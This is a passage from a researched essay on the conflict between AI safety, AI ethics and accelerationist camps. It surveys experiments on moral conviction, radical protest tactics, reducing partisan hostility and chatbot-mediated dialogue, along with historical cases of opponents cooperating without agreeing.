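Moral conviction makes people harder to bargain with but also more likely to act. Skitka and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 21 data sets, covering 40 issues and 39,085 cases, in which people with stronger moral convictions about a cause or candidate were more likely to vote and take part in activism. The link was equally strong on the political left and right. Other studies found it even after controlling for party loyalty, the strength of people's attitudes, and whether they thought their efforts would make a difference.

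A sense of duty seems to explain much of this. In three studies, on a strike by graduate assistants, a campaign for a faculty union and a compulsory test for undergraduates, people with stronger convictions planned to take more action because they felt obliged to. Neither expecting to succeed nor wanting to advance their group's interests explained the link. A campaign with poor odds, such as one for an international pause in AI development, needs people who act from duty, because those who join only when they expect to win would not take part.

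Moral conviction also helps people resist social pressure. Most people tend to go along with a majority, either to be accepted or because they assume it knows something they don't. Skitka and colleagues report that people do this less when they hold a moral conviction, even when they have to disagree in public. An engineer who thinks a release is dangerous when everyone else at the company thinks it is fine might need moral conviction to speak up.

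In a talk titled *The Social and Political Implications of Moral Conviction*, Skitka (2020) called the findings both "reassuring" and "terrifying". Moral convictions can stop people from obeying a malevolent authority, but they are also associated with rejecting the rule of law and accepting violence.

None of this research was about AI, and most of it is correlational, so activism may also strengthen convictions. Strong convictions don't give any one faction an advantage, since accelerationists who hold them should be just as ready to campaign. Someone can feel a duty to act without accusing anybody, but in practice the two are hard to separate. One study found that people with stronger convictions felt more hostile to their opponents, largely because they thought everyone had a moral obligation to support their side.

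### The fear of co-optation

Another reason some AI ethics researchers keep their distance from safety advocates is that they suspect an alliance would benefit the safety side and the AI industry at their own expense. *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community* quotes a critic of the TESCREAL movements who tweeted about "watching them amass more power", found institutes and win media attention.

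The tweet mostly expresses resentment, but there is a reasonable argument behind it that open confrontation keeps ethics researchers independent. If Anthropic or the large donors behind safety research also paid for joint projects, they could choose the questions. Ethics researchers would then lend their reputations to a programme that still put future systems first, and they might hesitate to criticize a company that was paying their partners.

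Co-optation is a stronger objection to sharing money than to supporting the same bill. The groups that defeated the federal moratorium on state AI laws did not have to adopt one another's research programmes. Someone could test whether co-optation happens by comparing what ethics researchers published before and after they accepted money from safety donors.

### Do radicals make moderates look reasonable?

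Confrontation by one group can also change how the public sees the rest of its movement. Researchers call this the radical flank effect. Moderates might look reasonable beside the radicals, or the public might decide that the whole movement is extreme.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had moderate or radical aims, and whether it used moderate or radical tactics. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate.

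In the experiment on the climate movement, the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars. These tactics raised support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. They also raised willingness to act on its behalf, for example by signing a petition, from 48.9 to 53.1. In the other experiment, on animal rights, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Radical aims made no clear difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment.

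Contrast seems to explain the effect. When the first climate group threw stones, participants rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical (14.9 out of 100 instead of 19.1), although its description had not changed. They then identified with it more and supported it more. But in the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

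A British study tested the idea by surveying 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25 motorway around London. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, from Social Change Lab, is an early account of the study, which Ostarek and colleagues published in 2024. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, but a United Nations climate summit held at the same time could explain that rise. The better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased the most also tended to warm the most to Friends of the Earth. The summit could partly explain this too, if it made some people pay more attention to all climate news.

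The largest experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no such benefit. In it, 8,001 French people saw one of four protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, or no protest. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement, and support for climate policies.

| Study | Support for a moderate group | Support for the wider cause |
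|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | Up 0.24 points out of 7 | No clear change |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | Up 3.8 points out of 100 | No clear change |
| Social Change Lab, climate | Up among people who became more aware of the radicals | No clear change linked to awareness |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | No increase | Down |

Other research suggests that radicals mostly harm their own standing. Two smaller studies described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) found that disruption alienated people from the activists but not from the climate cause. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against net zero policies, though its effect on support for the climate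 movement is less clear.

Simpson and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if people encountered the two groups further apart in time. Their participants read about both in quick succession, which made the contrast easy to see. After a longer gap, people might remember only that climate activists throw stones. Moderates can strengthen the contrast by publicly disowning the radicals, while opponents can weaken or even reverse the effect by persuading people that the two groups are the same.

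These studies don't show that harsh language helps a cause. Calling AI developers murderers is arguably closer to having a radical aim than to using radical tactics, such as blocking roads or breaking windows, and radical aims had no clear effect on support for moderates. The public also knows the AI groups less well than it knows Friends of the Earth, so it may struggle to tell moderates from radicals.

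### Violence and who gets the blame

AI groups have already faced this confusion. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development by legal means. Holly Elmore, who leads its separate American organization, says she expelled two activists who wanted to break the law (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). They founded Stop AI, which organized protests at OpenAI. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned the police that one of the founders was threatening to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year and remains committed to nonviolence.

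Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder after a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home on April 10, 2026, according to *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (OPB, 2026). In July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and details emerged about the suspect's mental health (*Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Altman's home also came under gunfire within three days of the first attack. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that authorities attributed the firebombing to hatred of AI.

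Other incidents arose from local disputes. *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (Dawn, 2026) reports that someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson after he supported a data centre project. By September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) had reported threats against local officials elsewhere in the country.

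Safety groups condemned the attack on Altman at once. The Future of Life Institute called it "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI acknowledged in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public forum, but said he had never had a role in the group. Stop AI said the suspect had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

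Supporters of the industry blamed the safety movement more broadly. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and technology investor, wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at "what they have helped incite" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that airing such ideas does "have consequences", NonZero Newsletter reports. Altman was more conciliatory, welcoming good-faith criticism and asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*.

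Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* argues that when people believe the end is near, ordinary ethical rules may seem not to apply. This criticism deserves a serious answer, and it is consistent with the finding that people tolerate violence more readily when it serves an outcome they see as moral. But tolerating violence in a survey is very different from committing it, and a great many people have read predictions of extinction without attacking anyone.

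The blame may also extend beyond safety advocates. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports experts saying that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can also make people desperate. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the most alarming reaction to the attack came from Instagram commenters with no apparent connection to AI safety, many of whom cheered it.

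PauseAI argues that organized movements make violence less likely by giving frightened people something peaceful to do. This is plausible but untested, and the suspect had access to two such movements. Opponents such as Krishnan and Lehane have tied moderates to a violent individual, which is how a radical flank could start to harm a movement. Whether their remarks made PauseAI less popular is unknown.

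### Does enmity itself make AI more dangerous?

A month before the attack, Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, warned safety advocates about hostile rhetoric for a different reason. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (Critch, 2026) distinguishes conflict, in which the parties may still look for a solution that suits both, from enmity, in which they have given up looking. Its main example is a tweet in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could.

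The argument starts from the claim that telling people they have enemies can help create those enemies. The evidence is only indirect, because the research on groups that overestimate each other's hostility did not test the effect of a public accusation like Yudkowsky's.

Critch then argues that people who expect to be attacked are less likely to seek a deal. This step has the most support, since people with strong moral convictions compromised less with apparent opponents in bargaining experiments. But the White House Accord shows that it doesn't always hold.

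The last step in the argument is that failed deals lead to catastrophe, as hostile groups use powerful AI against each other or the world. There is no direct evidence for this step, which depends on how dangerous AI becomes and on whether calmer language would have produced a deal. Critch doesn't claim to have settled this, and accepts that the benefits of frank discussion may outweigh the harm.

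Several people who replied to the essay thought moral confrontation can help a cause. One pointed out that hostility is often one-sided, and that if a company already treats the public as an enemy, warning people may protect them. Others objected that softening a warning to keep good relations is a kind of dishonesty. Someone who thinks AI companies may kill everyone, but describes them as partners with a different view, is hiding what they believe, and listeners may reasonably conclude that the danger isn't so great. Frankness also helps people plan, because a plan that relies on Altman and Amodei cooperating will fail if they can't stand each other.

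Another reply suggested that people can be honest without promoting enmity if they say that someone is doing a terrible thing, but not that they are a terrible kind of person. A developer can stop doing something, but may see no point in listening after being told they are evil.

### Winning over the public or the other side

Confrontation could help a cause with the public while damaging relations between the factions. In the protest studies, members of the public gave their views on organizations they would probably never have to work with. The studies didn't measure whether radical protests made it harder for moderates to negotiate with a company, or for researchers to find co-authors in the other faction.

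Which effect matters more depends on whose agreement a plan needs. One participant in the discussion of Critch's essay saw little point in persuading individual AI researchers to quit, because others would take their jobs, and wanted to stop the work altogether. A campaign for a law against the work needs the support of voters and legislators, and could succeed even if it angered every AI company. Voluntary restraint, however, needs the cooperation of the people being accused. Many employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but fewer would probably have signed a letter that called them murderers.

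## What has reduced hostility between opposed groups in experiments?

A plan that needs its opponents' consent is more likely to work if the two sides are less hostile to each other. Psychologists and political scientists have tested dozens of ways to reduce hostility between groups, mostly on American Democrats and Republicans. Most of these methods reduce hostility slightly, and most of the effect disappears within weeks.

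### The largest tests

In the biggest comparison, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) tested the treatments on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. They chose the 25 with the help of an expert panel from 252 proposals that academics and activists had submitted through an open call. Participants watched a video, read a text or did an exercise online, then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer and decided how much of 50 cents to give a stranger who supported that party.

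Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced animosity towards the other party. The average fall was 5.0 points out of 100, about as much as American partisan hostility has risen every eight years since the late 1970s. Participants' behaviour also changed a little. People in the control group gave away 17.6 cents, and the treatments raised that by 2.2 cents on average.

The table shows how far some of the treatments lowered a 100-point score that combines the thermometer with the gift.

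| What participants saw or did | Fall in animosity |
|---|---|
| Watched strangers with opposed politics get on well | 10.5 |
| Read that most Democrats and Republicans are tired of political conflict | 10.2 |
| Read that both parties share an American identity | 9.2 |
| Watched five people explain what others may miss about them | 9.0 |
| Read that everyone shares the same moral foundations | 5.1 |
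| Learned how far the two parties agree on eight policies | 3.4 |
| Read how suffering had shaped an opponent's views | 2.1 |
| Imagined their own views after a different upbringing | 1.8 |
| Read that their own party would keep dominating politics | none |

The most effective video is a beer advertisement, which Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) describe in *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*. Six people state their views on subjects such as feminism and climate change, then work in pairs to assemble what turns out to be a bar. They see a recording of their partner's opposing views only after they finish. Given the choice to leave or discuss their differences over a beer, all six stay.

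Presenting facts about what the two sides agree on reduced hostility much less than presenting likeable people. This is discouraging for the AI conflict, because people trying to reconcile safety and ethics researchers have mostly pointed to shared concerns. A video that presented the super-rich as a common enemy of both parties was also among the weakest treatments.

Explaining where opponents' beliefs come from also had little effect in this comparison. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* reports that a longer version worked better. Participants read one opponent's detailed life story, followed by statements that everyone in that party has such a story and that future experiences could change party members.

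Some treatments corrected misperceptions. In one, participants guessed how many supporters of the other party would back undemocratic actions, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and then learned that the true number was much lower than they had guessed. This lowered their own support for such actions by 5.8 points, more than any other treatment. By contrast, the text about people tired of conflict made participants like their opponents more but slightly increased their support for undemocratic actions.

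Treatments that reduced animosity more also tended to reduce opposition to cooperation between the parties more, with a correlation of 0.60 across the 25 treatments. This result is more hopeful than that of Broockman and colleagues' trust-game experiments, in which warmer feelings did not change political choices. But only six treatments clearly reduced opposition to cooperation, and the questions were about cooperation in general rather than specific compromises like those Ryan tested.

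### How long the effects last

Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 participants again about two weeks later to see whether the effects of ten treatments, including the seven strongest, had lasted. Six of the ten still had a measurable effect on animosity, but on average only about a third of the original effect remained.

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (Olson, 2025) reports that the three researchers consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool, although it is hard to provide on a large scale. They also want changes in how political leaders behave and in the incentives that reward conflict.

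### Does warmth stop people harming opponents?

Fetchenhauer and colleagues tested the beer advertisement with what they call the nastiness game. Player A can keep $2.50 or pass it to player B. If A passes it on, B keeps the $2.50 and decides whether A gets $3.75 or nothing. B gains nothing by denying A the money.

In a study of 494 Americans shortly before the 2024 election, 34.0% left a trusting political opponent with nothing, while 8.1% did this to someone from their own party. The rate for opponents is about twice the share who made the hostile choice in Tappin and McKay's studies. Of those who left an opponent with nothing, 46% chose the most extreme answer, that this was definitely what they should do.

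In the next study, half of about 1,000 participants watched the advertisement before playing. It raised their liking for opponents from 2.92 to 3.11 on a seven-point scale, a much smaller change than in the earlier test. Viewers were not clearly more willing to trust an opponent with their money, but the share who left a trusting opponent with nothing fell from 28.5% to 21.9%. The advertisement had no clear effect on how many people were nasty only to opponents, so part of its effect may have been to make viewers kinder to everyone.

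Friendliness alone may therefore not reconcile AI factions if some of their members think it would be wrong to help the other side.

### When conversation fails

Talking to a real opponent can have a larger effect than watching a video. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, had Democrats and Republicans talk to each other about their perfect day. Hostility fell by about as much as it had risen over two decades, and participants thought the other party had more respect for people like them. These effects were gone within three months. The conversations did not improve a broad range of attitudes relevant to democratic accountability, even immediately afterwards.

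The effect of a conversation depended on its topic. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs who debated their disagreements in Santoro and Broockman's research did not become less hostile. In the British experiment described in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, a discussion raised sympathy for the other side's voters by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale, and willingness to discuss politics with them by the same amount, but these benefits were smaller when the partners disagreed.

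AI researchers who meet to settle a dispute can't talk only about their perfect day, but they don't have to start with the dispute. The people in the beer advertisement built something together before they heard each other's opinions. A workshop could likewise begin with a task both sides want done, such as finding errors in a benchmark, and leave the question of extinction for later.

People must also agree to talk, and many would rather not. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked partisans to choose between three minutes of text chat about immigration with a live opponent and a period spent thinking about their own death. They varied the length of that period for each participant, and the length at which participants had no preference averaged 9.65 minutes. People who take part in studies of conversation are therefore probably more willing to talk than most, and the results may not apply to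 those who would refuse.

### Arguing from the other side's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of moral values the audience already holds. It can persuade opponents without first changing how they feel about each other. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer have studied it since 2013. In one of their studies, American conservatives changed their opinions on same-sex marriage after reading a message that described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans.

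A safety advocate could use the same technique with an accelerationist who values liberty by arguing that a machine nobody can switch off threatens everyone's freedom. An accelerationist might tell an ethics researcher that cheap, open AI models would reach people who can't afford lawyers or tutors. Both speakers would be asking listeners to change their minds about a policy without giving up their values.

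The risk is that people who accept a moral argument will then hold their new position as a moral conviction. An accelerationist persuaded that uncontrollable AI violates liberty might support a licensing law but refuse the concessions needed to pass it.

### Moral and practical arguments about technology

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tested for this side effect in three studies of Americans, reported in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*. The first study (2,151 participants) concerned crime-surveillance technology, and the other two (1,590 and 1,015 participants) concerned algorithms that help companies decide whom to hire. Of the persuasion research here, this is the most relevant to how to argue about AI.

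In the first two studies, participants read a neutral description of the technology and rated their support for it and their moral conviction. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a message and repeated the questions. The third study took place in a single session. Some messages made a moral case against the technology, stressing harm, lost liberty or unfair bias. Others made a practical case that it was expensive and inefficient. The control group read only the neutral description.

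The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference from the control group divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Study | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: surveillance | Moral (harm) | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| 1: surveillance | Moral (liberty) | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| 1: surveillance | Practical | −0.43 | −0.10 (p = 0.08) |
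| 2: hiring | Moral (harm and fairness) | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| 2: hiring | Practical | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3: hiring | Moral (harm and fairness) | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| 3: hiring | Practical | −0.67 | −0.20 |

Moral and practical messages were about equally persuasive, but the moral messages strengthened people's moral conviction while the practical ones weakened it. If scores follow a bell curve, the effect of 0.55 means that the average reader of the moral message had a stronger moral conviction than about 71% of the control group.

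The first study also tested moral reframing. All the messages persuaded people, but matching them to the reader's values made no clear difference. The researchers had predicted that people whose attitudes rested on concerns about liberty would respond best to the liberty message, and those concerned about harm to the harm message.

Only the third study measured compromise. Participants rated two candidates for mayor who both shared their view of hiring algorithms, one who would negotiate and one who wouldn't. Readers of the moral message supported the uncompromising candidate more than readers of the practical message (d = 0.16) and the control group (d = 0.22) did. Support for the candidate who would negotiate did not clearly differ between groups. Questions about working for a compromising or an uncompromising manager gave mixed results.

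Participants then played a bargaining game for money with a partner who held the opposite view. Each chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if both chose the same one. Participants who had read the moral message offered their partners less than the control group did (d = 0.16), while those who had read the practical message offered about as much.

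Practical arguments avoided the damage that moral ones did, but they made people no more willing to compromise than reading no argument did. They also made people more certain of their position and more extreme. An advocate who relies on practical arguments may create firm opponents of a technology who don't see their opposition as a moral matter.

The likely reasons for these effects fit the research on how attitudes become moral. The moral messages caused more anger and disgust, and people who felt more disgust had stronger moral convictions. The practical messages made people think more about financial cost, and people who did had weaker convictions. The links between these reactions and conviction are correlations, so they are only suggestive evidence of what caused the effects.

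The practical arguments in these studies gave different reasons from the moral ones, not the same reasons in calmer words. An ethics researcher can truthfully tell a city council that a biased policing tool also wastes money, and a safety advocate can say that reporting incidents saves companies from repeating one another's expensive failures. But the main argument for preventing extinction is that everyone would die, and putting it in financial terms doesn't make it a practical argument. Leaving it out would hide the speaker's real reason, which is the kind of dishonesty some of Critch's readers objected to. A campaign that gives up moral arguments may also lose the volunteers who act from a sense of duty.

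### Chatbots that speak for the other side

Researchers can now study these conversations using chatbots, which can represent either party and take either side of an argument. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American partisans wrote down their view on an issue of their choice and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and whether it agreed with the participant.

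Affective polarization fell most, by 5.29 points, when a chatbot from the other party unexpectedly agreed with participants, mainly because they became warmer towards that party. They also thought its supporters' views were closer to their own, although their own views did not change. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, polarization fell by 3.12 points, but mainly because they liked their own side less. People trying to reduce hostility may not want that result, even though it lowers the polarization score.

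Disagreement from the other party's chatbot also seemed to lower polarization, by 3.02 points, but the effect disappeared among participants who understood which side the chatbot was taking.

These figures compare each conversation with one in which a chatbot from the participant's own party agreed with them. If that agreement made people more partisan, the comparison overstates how much the other conversations helped. At least four weeks later, the differences in affective polarization had disappeared. Participants also found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying than agreement from their own side, so few people might seek them out.

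Lira Luttges and colleagues got good results from chatbots that simply represented a typical opponent. In one of their five studies, 500 partisans spent ten minutes learning what the other side thought about environmental policy. Their warmth towards that side rose by 4.3 points, and their beliefs about its views became more accurate. The chatbots expressed more extreme views than real party supporters do, but Democrats had misjudged Republicans so badly that even a somewhat exaggerated Republican chatbot made their beliefs more accurate.

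In another study, with 1,069 people, five minutes with such a chatbot made participants more likely to choose a real conversation with an opponent over thinking about death. The conversation was chosen by 67% of them, compared with 61% of people who had chatted about cats and dogs. This is useful because reluctance to talk is one of the main obstacles to real contact. But in a study of 1,104 Democrats, an immediate gain of 9.75 points in warmth shrank to about 1 point after a week, too small to distinguish clearly from zero.

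Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, found several designs that were less effective at reducing hostility. They asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view, most of them with a chatbot that took the opposite position and some by writing an essay alone. Hostility fell more among people who defended their own view against the chatbot (d = 0.21), although the researchers had expected playing devil's advocate to open people's minds, as it had in classroom debates.

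People who argued against their own view with a chatbot also felt less empathy for the other side than people who did so in an essay (d = 0.53). The chatbot eloquently defended their real view, which may have discouraged them from reconsidering it. A collaborative tone made this exercise less harmful, but a small bonus payment did not reduce hostility. Averaged over all the designs, talking to a chatbot was not clearly better than writing an essay, although only 58 people wrote essays, too few for a precise comparison.

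Hostility had also rebounded by the second session, two weeks later. An exploratory analysis found that empathy rose between sessions among people who had argued against their own view. The researchers had not predicted this increase, so it needs testing in a larger study.

### What transfers to people who know one another?

Some of these treatments are less useful for the AI factions, because their leading members number perhaps a few thousand and many know their opponents by name. Participants in the megastudy were judging tens of millions of strangers, so one likeable example could improve their picture of the group. A safety researcher who dislikes a particular critic after years of reading her posts won't change his mind about her because a video shows him a more likeable critic.

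In one megastudy treatment, people wrote about a supporter of the other party whom they liked and respected, and this reduced their animosity. Researchers who have worked across the safety–ethics divide could easily do the same for someone on the other side, and could also introduce that person to their colleagues.

Correcting misperceptions would require someone to find out what the factions think of each other. A survey could ask safety researchers how seriously they take discrimination, then ask ethics researchers to guess the answers. It could also ask ethics researchers how seriously they take the risk of extinction and have safety researchers guess. If the guesses were too low, publishing them alongside the real answers would be an inexpensive way to try to correct them.

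Unexpected agreement from an opponent looks promising because members of a small field notice who said what. Arvind Narayanan, for example, admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction charge, and his admission is more credible than a chatbot's agreement because he put his reputation behind it. But people who agree with opponents in public may annoy their own side. In the chatbot experiment, participants were least satisfied when their own party's chatbot disagreed with them.

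Chatbots probably have little to offer these professionals, who can read their opponents' papers or write to them. A chatbot might help a newcomer who has heard about a faction only from its opponents, as long as someone checks the chatbot's answers against what the faction's members say.

A more serious problem is that the effects faded. Participants went back to the same news and social media after each experiment, and AI researchers go back to the same feeds, employers and funders after a workshop. But unlike most participants, AI researchers can meet again and work together for months. None of these brief experiments tested contact that long, or included people whose job is to attack the other side.

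The findings on practical arguments may transfer best to legislators, officials and company staff who have not yet taken a side. They resemble the participants, most of whom had probably thought little about hiring algorithms before the study. Committed accelerationists have heard the practical case for regulation many times and have an answer to it.

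## How have opposed camps worked together without agreeing?

Some committed opponents have worked together for years by finding tasks that let everyone keep their convictions. In most experiments, by contrast, warm feelings towards opponents fade within weeks.

### Six leaders in the abortion dispute

On December 30, 1994, John Salvi attacked two abortion clinics in Brookline, Massachusetts, killing a receptionist at each and wounding five others. The state's governor and Boston's Catholic cardinal were among those who called for leaders on both sides to talk. In July 1995, the Public Conversations Project, a Boston group that runs discussions between opponents, invited six women to meet four times. Three held senior posts in organizations opposed to abortion, two ran abortion-rights organizations, and the sixth, Anne Fowler, was an Episcopal priest who supported abortion rights. They went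 on to meet for more than 150 hours over nearly five and a half years.

The women kept the meetings secret until *Talking with the Enemy* (Fowler, Gamble and colleagues, 2001) described them in the Boston Globe. Frances Hogan, a lawyer who opposed abortion, had feared "a scandal" if people thought she believed reasonable people could differ on abortion. Melissa Kogut, who ran an abortion-rights group, had wondered how to justify spending time on something that might be futile to her board. Secrecy helped with both worries because nobody had to defend her attendance to her own supporters.

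The organizers wanted the women to talk openly, come to respect one another, calm the public argument and make further shootings less likely. They didn't ask the women to compromise or find common ground. The women agreed to use words the others could at least tolerate, and not to interrupt, grandstand or make personal attacks. Each spoke for herself, not for her organization. The hardest rule was to stop arguing for their cause. Hogan never stopped hoping the others would change their minds, and found it a strain not to try to persuade them.

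At the first meeting, the two sides struggled to agree on terms. Nicki Gamble, the head of the state's Planned Parenthood league, would never call her opponents "pro-life" because she thought her own cause was pro-life too. The group settled uneasily on "human fetus" after one side rejected "unborn baby" and the other rejected "fetus". They also listed phrases that made it hard for them to think clearly, including "murderers" for one side and "products of conception" for the other. AI factions could quickly write a similar list, starting with "doomer" and "eugenics".

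By the first anniversary of the shootings, a Globe reporter who didn't know about the meetings had noticed that some activists were speaking more calmly. Hogan still believed abortion was killing, but told a radio interviewer she did not call it murder. She had found that milder language was also "better politics", because it reached people who would not have listened before.

The women also came to trust one another with information. The abortion opponents warned Gamble when they thought she might be in imminent danger. In February 1996, Donald Spitz, an activist from Virginia who had praised Salvi's attack, announced that he was coming to Boston. Madeline McComish, the president of Massachusetts Citizens for Life, wrote to tell him he wasn't welcome, and Hogan and a colleague also signed the letter. He and his allies suggested McComish was betraying the cause, but Spitz stayed away.

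None of the six changed her mind about abortion, and all became firmer in their views. McComish said her breakthrough came when she realized "we were never going to agree", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons of Boston's secret abortion talks* (2022). Hogan later said that "there is no common ground" (National Catholic Reporter's *Reducing angry rhetoric helped abortion dialogue*).

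Most of this evidence comes from the participants, who were proud of what they had done. The calmer language might have come from the shock of the murders, or from the public appeals of the governor and the cardinal. The letter to Spitz and the warnings to Gamble are better evidence because they are actions, and the letter somewhat damaged its writers' standing on their own side. But abortion opponents also had their own reason to keep violent men away, since they feared the public would connect their cause with the murders.

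The closest parallel in AI is the attack on Sam Altman's home. The suspect had posted on the forums of two protest groups. Such groups and AI companies could set up a private channel for warning each other about threats without anyone having to change their mind about pausing AI development.

### The Great Bear Rainforest

Environmentalists and logging companies fought over 6.4 million hectares of forest on the coast of British Columbia. Unlike the women in Boston, they had to divide something between them. According to an interview in The Globe and Mail, activists who had already organized boycotts to stop companies from logging old trees coined the name "Great Bear Rainforest" in 1997 as a campaign strategy.

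The activists' bargaining power came from the companies' customers. German publishers had paper contracts worth $600 million in the province, and their representative met both sides and demanded that they settle, according to a history on the website of the Rainforest Solutions Project, the environmental groups' coalition. *Historic milestone reached in protecting Canada's Great Bear Rainforest*, Greenpeace's announcement of an early deal, adds that Canadian and British fund managers had sold their shares in logging companies and that Home Depot had voiced concern. The companies had bargaining power too, since they could keep cutting trees while the campaign went on.

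In 2001 each side paused what the other feared most. The environmental groups suspended their campaign against the province's wood and paper, and the companies put off logging in about 100 untouched valleys. According to the UBC Wiki, the pause also let many First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of the coast, influence how the land would be managed.

Filling in the details took another 15 years. According to the B.C. government's *GBR agreement highlights*, negotiators made their recommendations in 2003 and 2004, the province and First Nations made their decision in 2006, and the first legal orders followed in 2007. In 2009 the province changed those orders to protect half of the natural level of old-growth forest, and the final order came in 2016.

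The parties disagree about why cooperation worked in the Great Bear Rainforest. A representative of the forestry companies credited "collaboration not conflict" (*Industry Welcomes Conservation Agreement in Great Bear Rainforest*). Canopy, an environmental group that works with corporate customers, credits the buyers, who sent letters when talks went badly to remind the negotiators that the world was watching (*Global Companies Played Key Role in Precedent-Setting Great Bear Agreement*). Both groups offer explanations that reflect well on themselves, and both may be partly right. The boycotts brought the companies into negotiations, and suspending the boycotts allowed the two sides to work together.

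The activists could offer to end their campaign as part of a deal because they controlled it. A campaign group could likewise offer to stop its advertisements against one AI company, and a super PAC could offer to stop attacking a candidate, but nobody controls what thousands of people post on X. Safety advocates also have no obvious equivalent of the German publishers, though banks and hospitals that buy AI systems might fill that role if they insisted on independent audits.

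Forests are also easier to divide than some AI risks. An environmentalist who saves half the valleys has protected that half even if the rest are lost. A safety advocate who thinks that a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone gains much less if half the companies are careful. Many of the harms that concern ethics researchers can be reduced piece by piece, since each police force that drops a biased tool spares the people the tool would have misidentified.

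### Opponents who design a test together

Bargaining can't settle disputes about what is true. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents jointly design a test or inquiry meant to pinpoint or settle their disagreement. Because they agree on the method beforehand, the losing side finds it harder to call the test unfair.

Adversarial collaboration seldom produces a clear winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had tried it. About 34% said they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory held.

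In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known attempt on AI, bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls.

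| Median answer, unless stated | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 domain experts | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts |
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same chance, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
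| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

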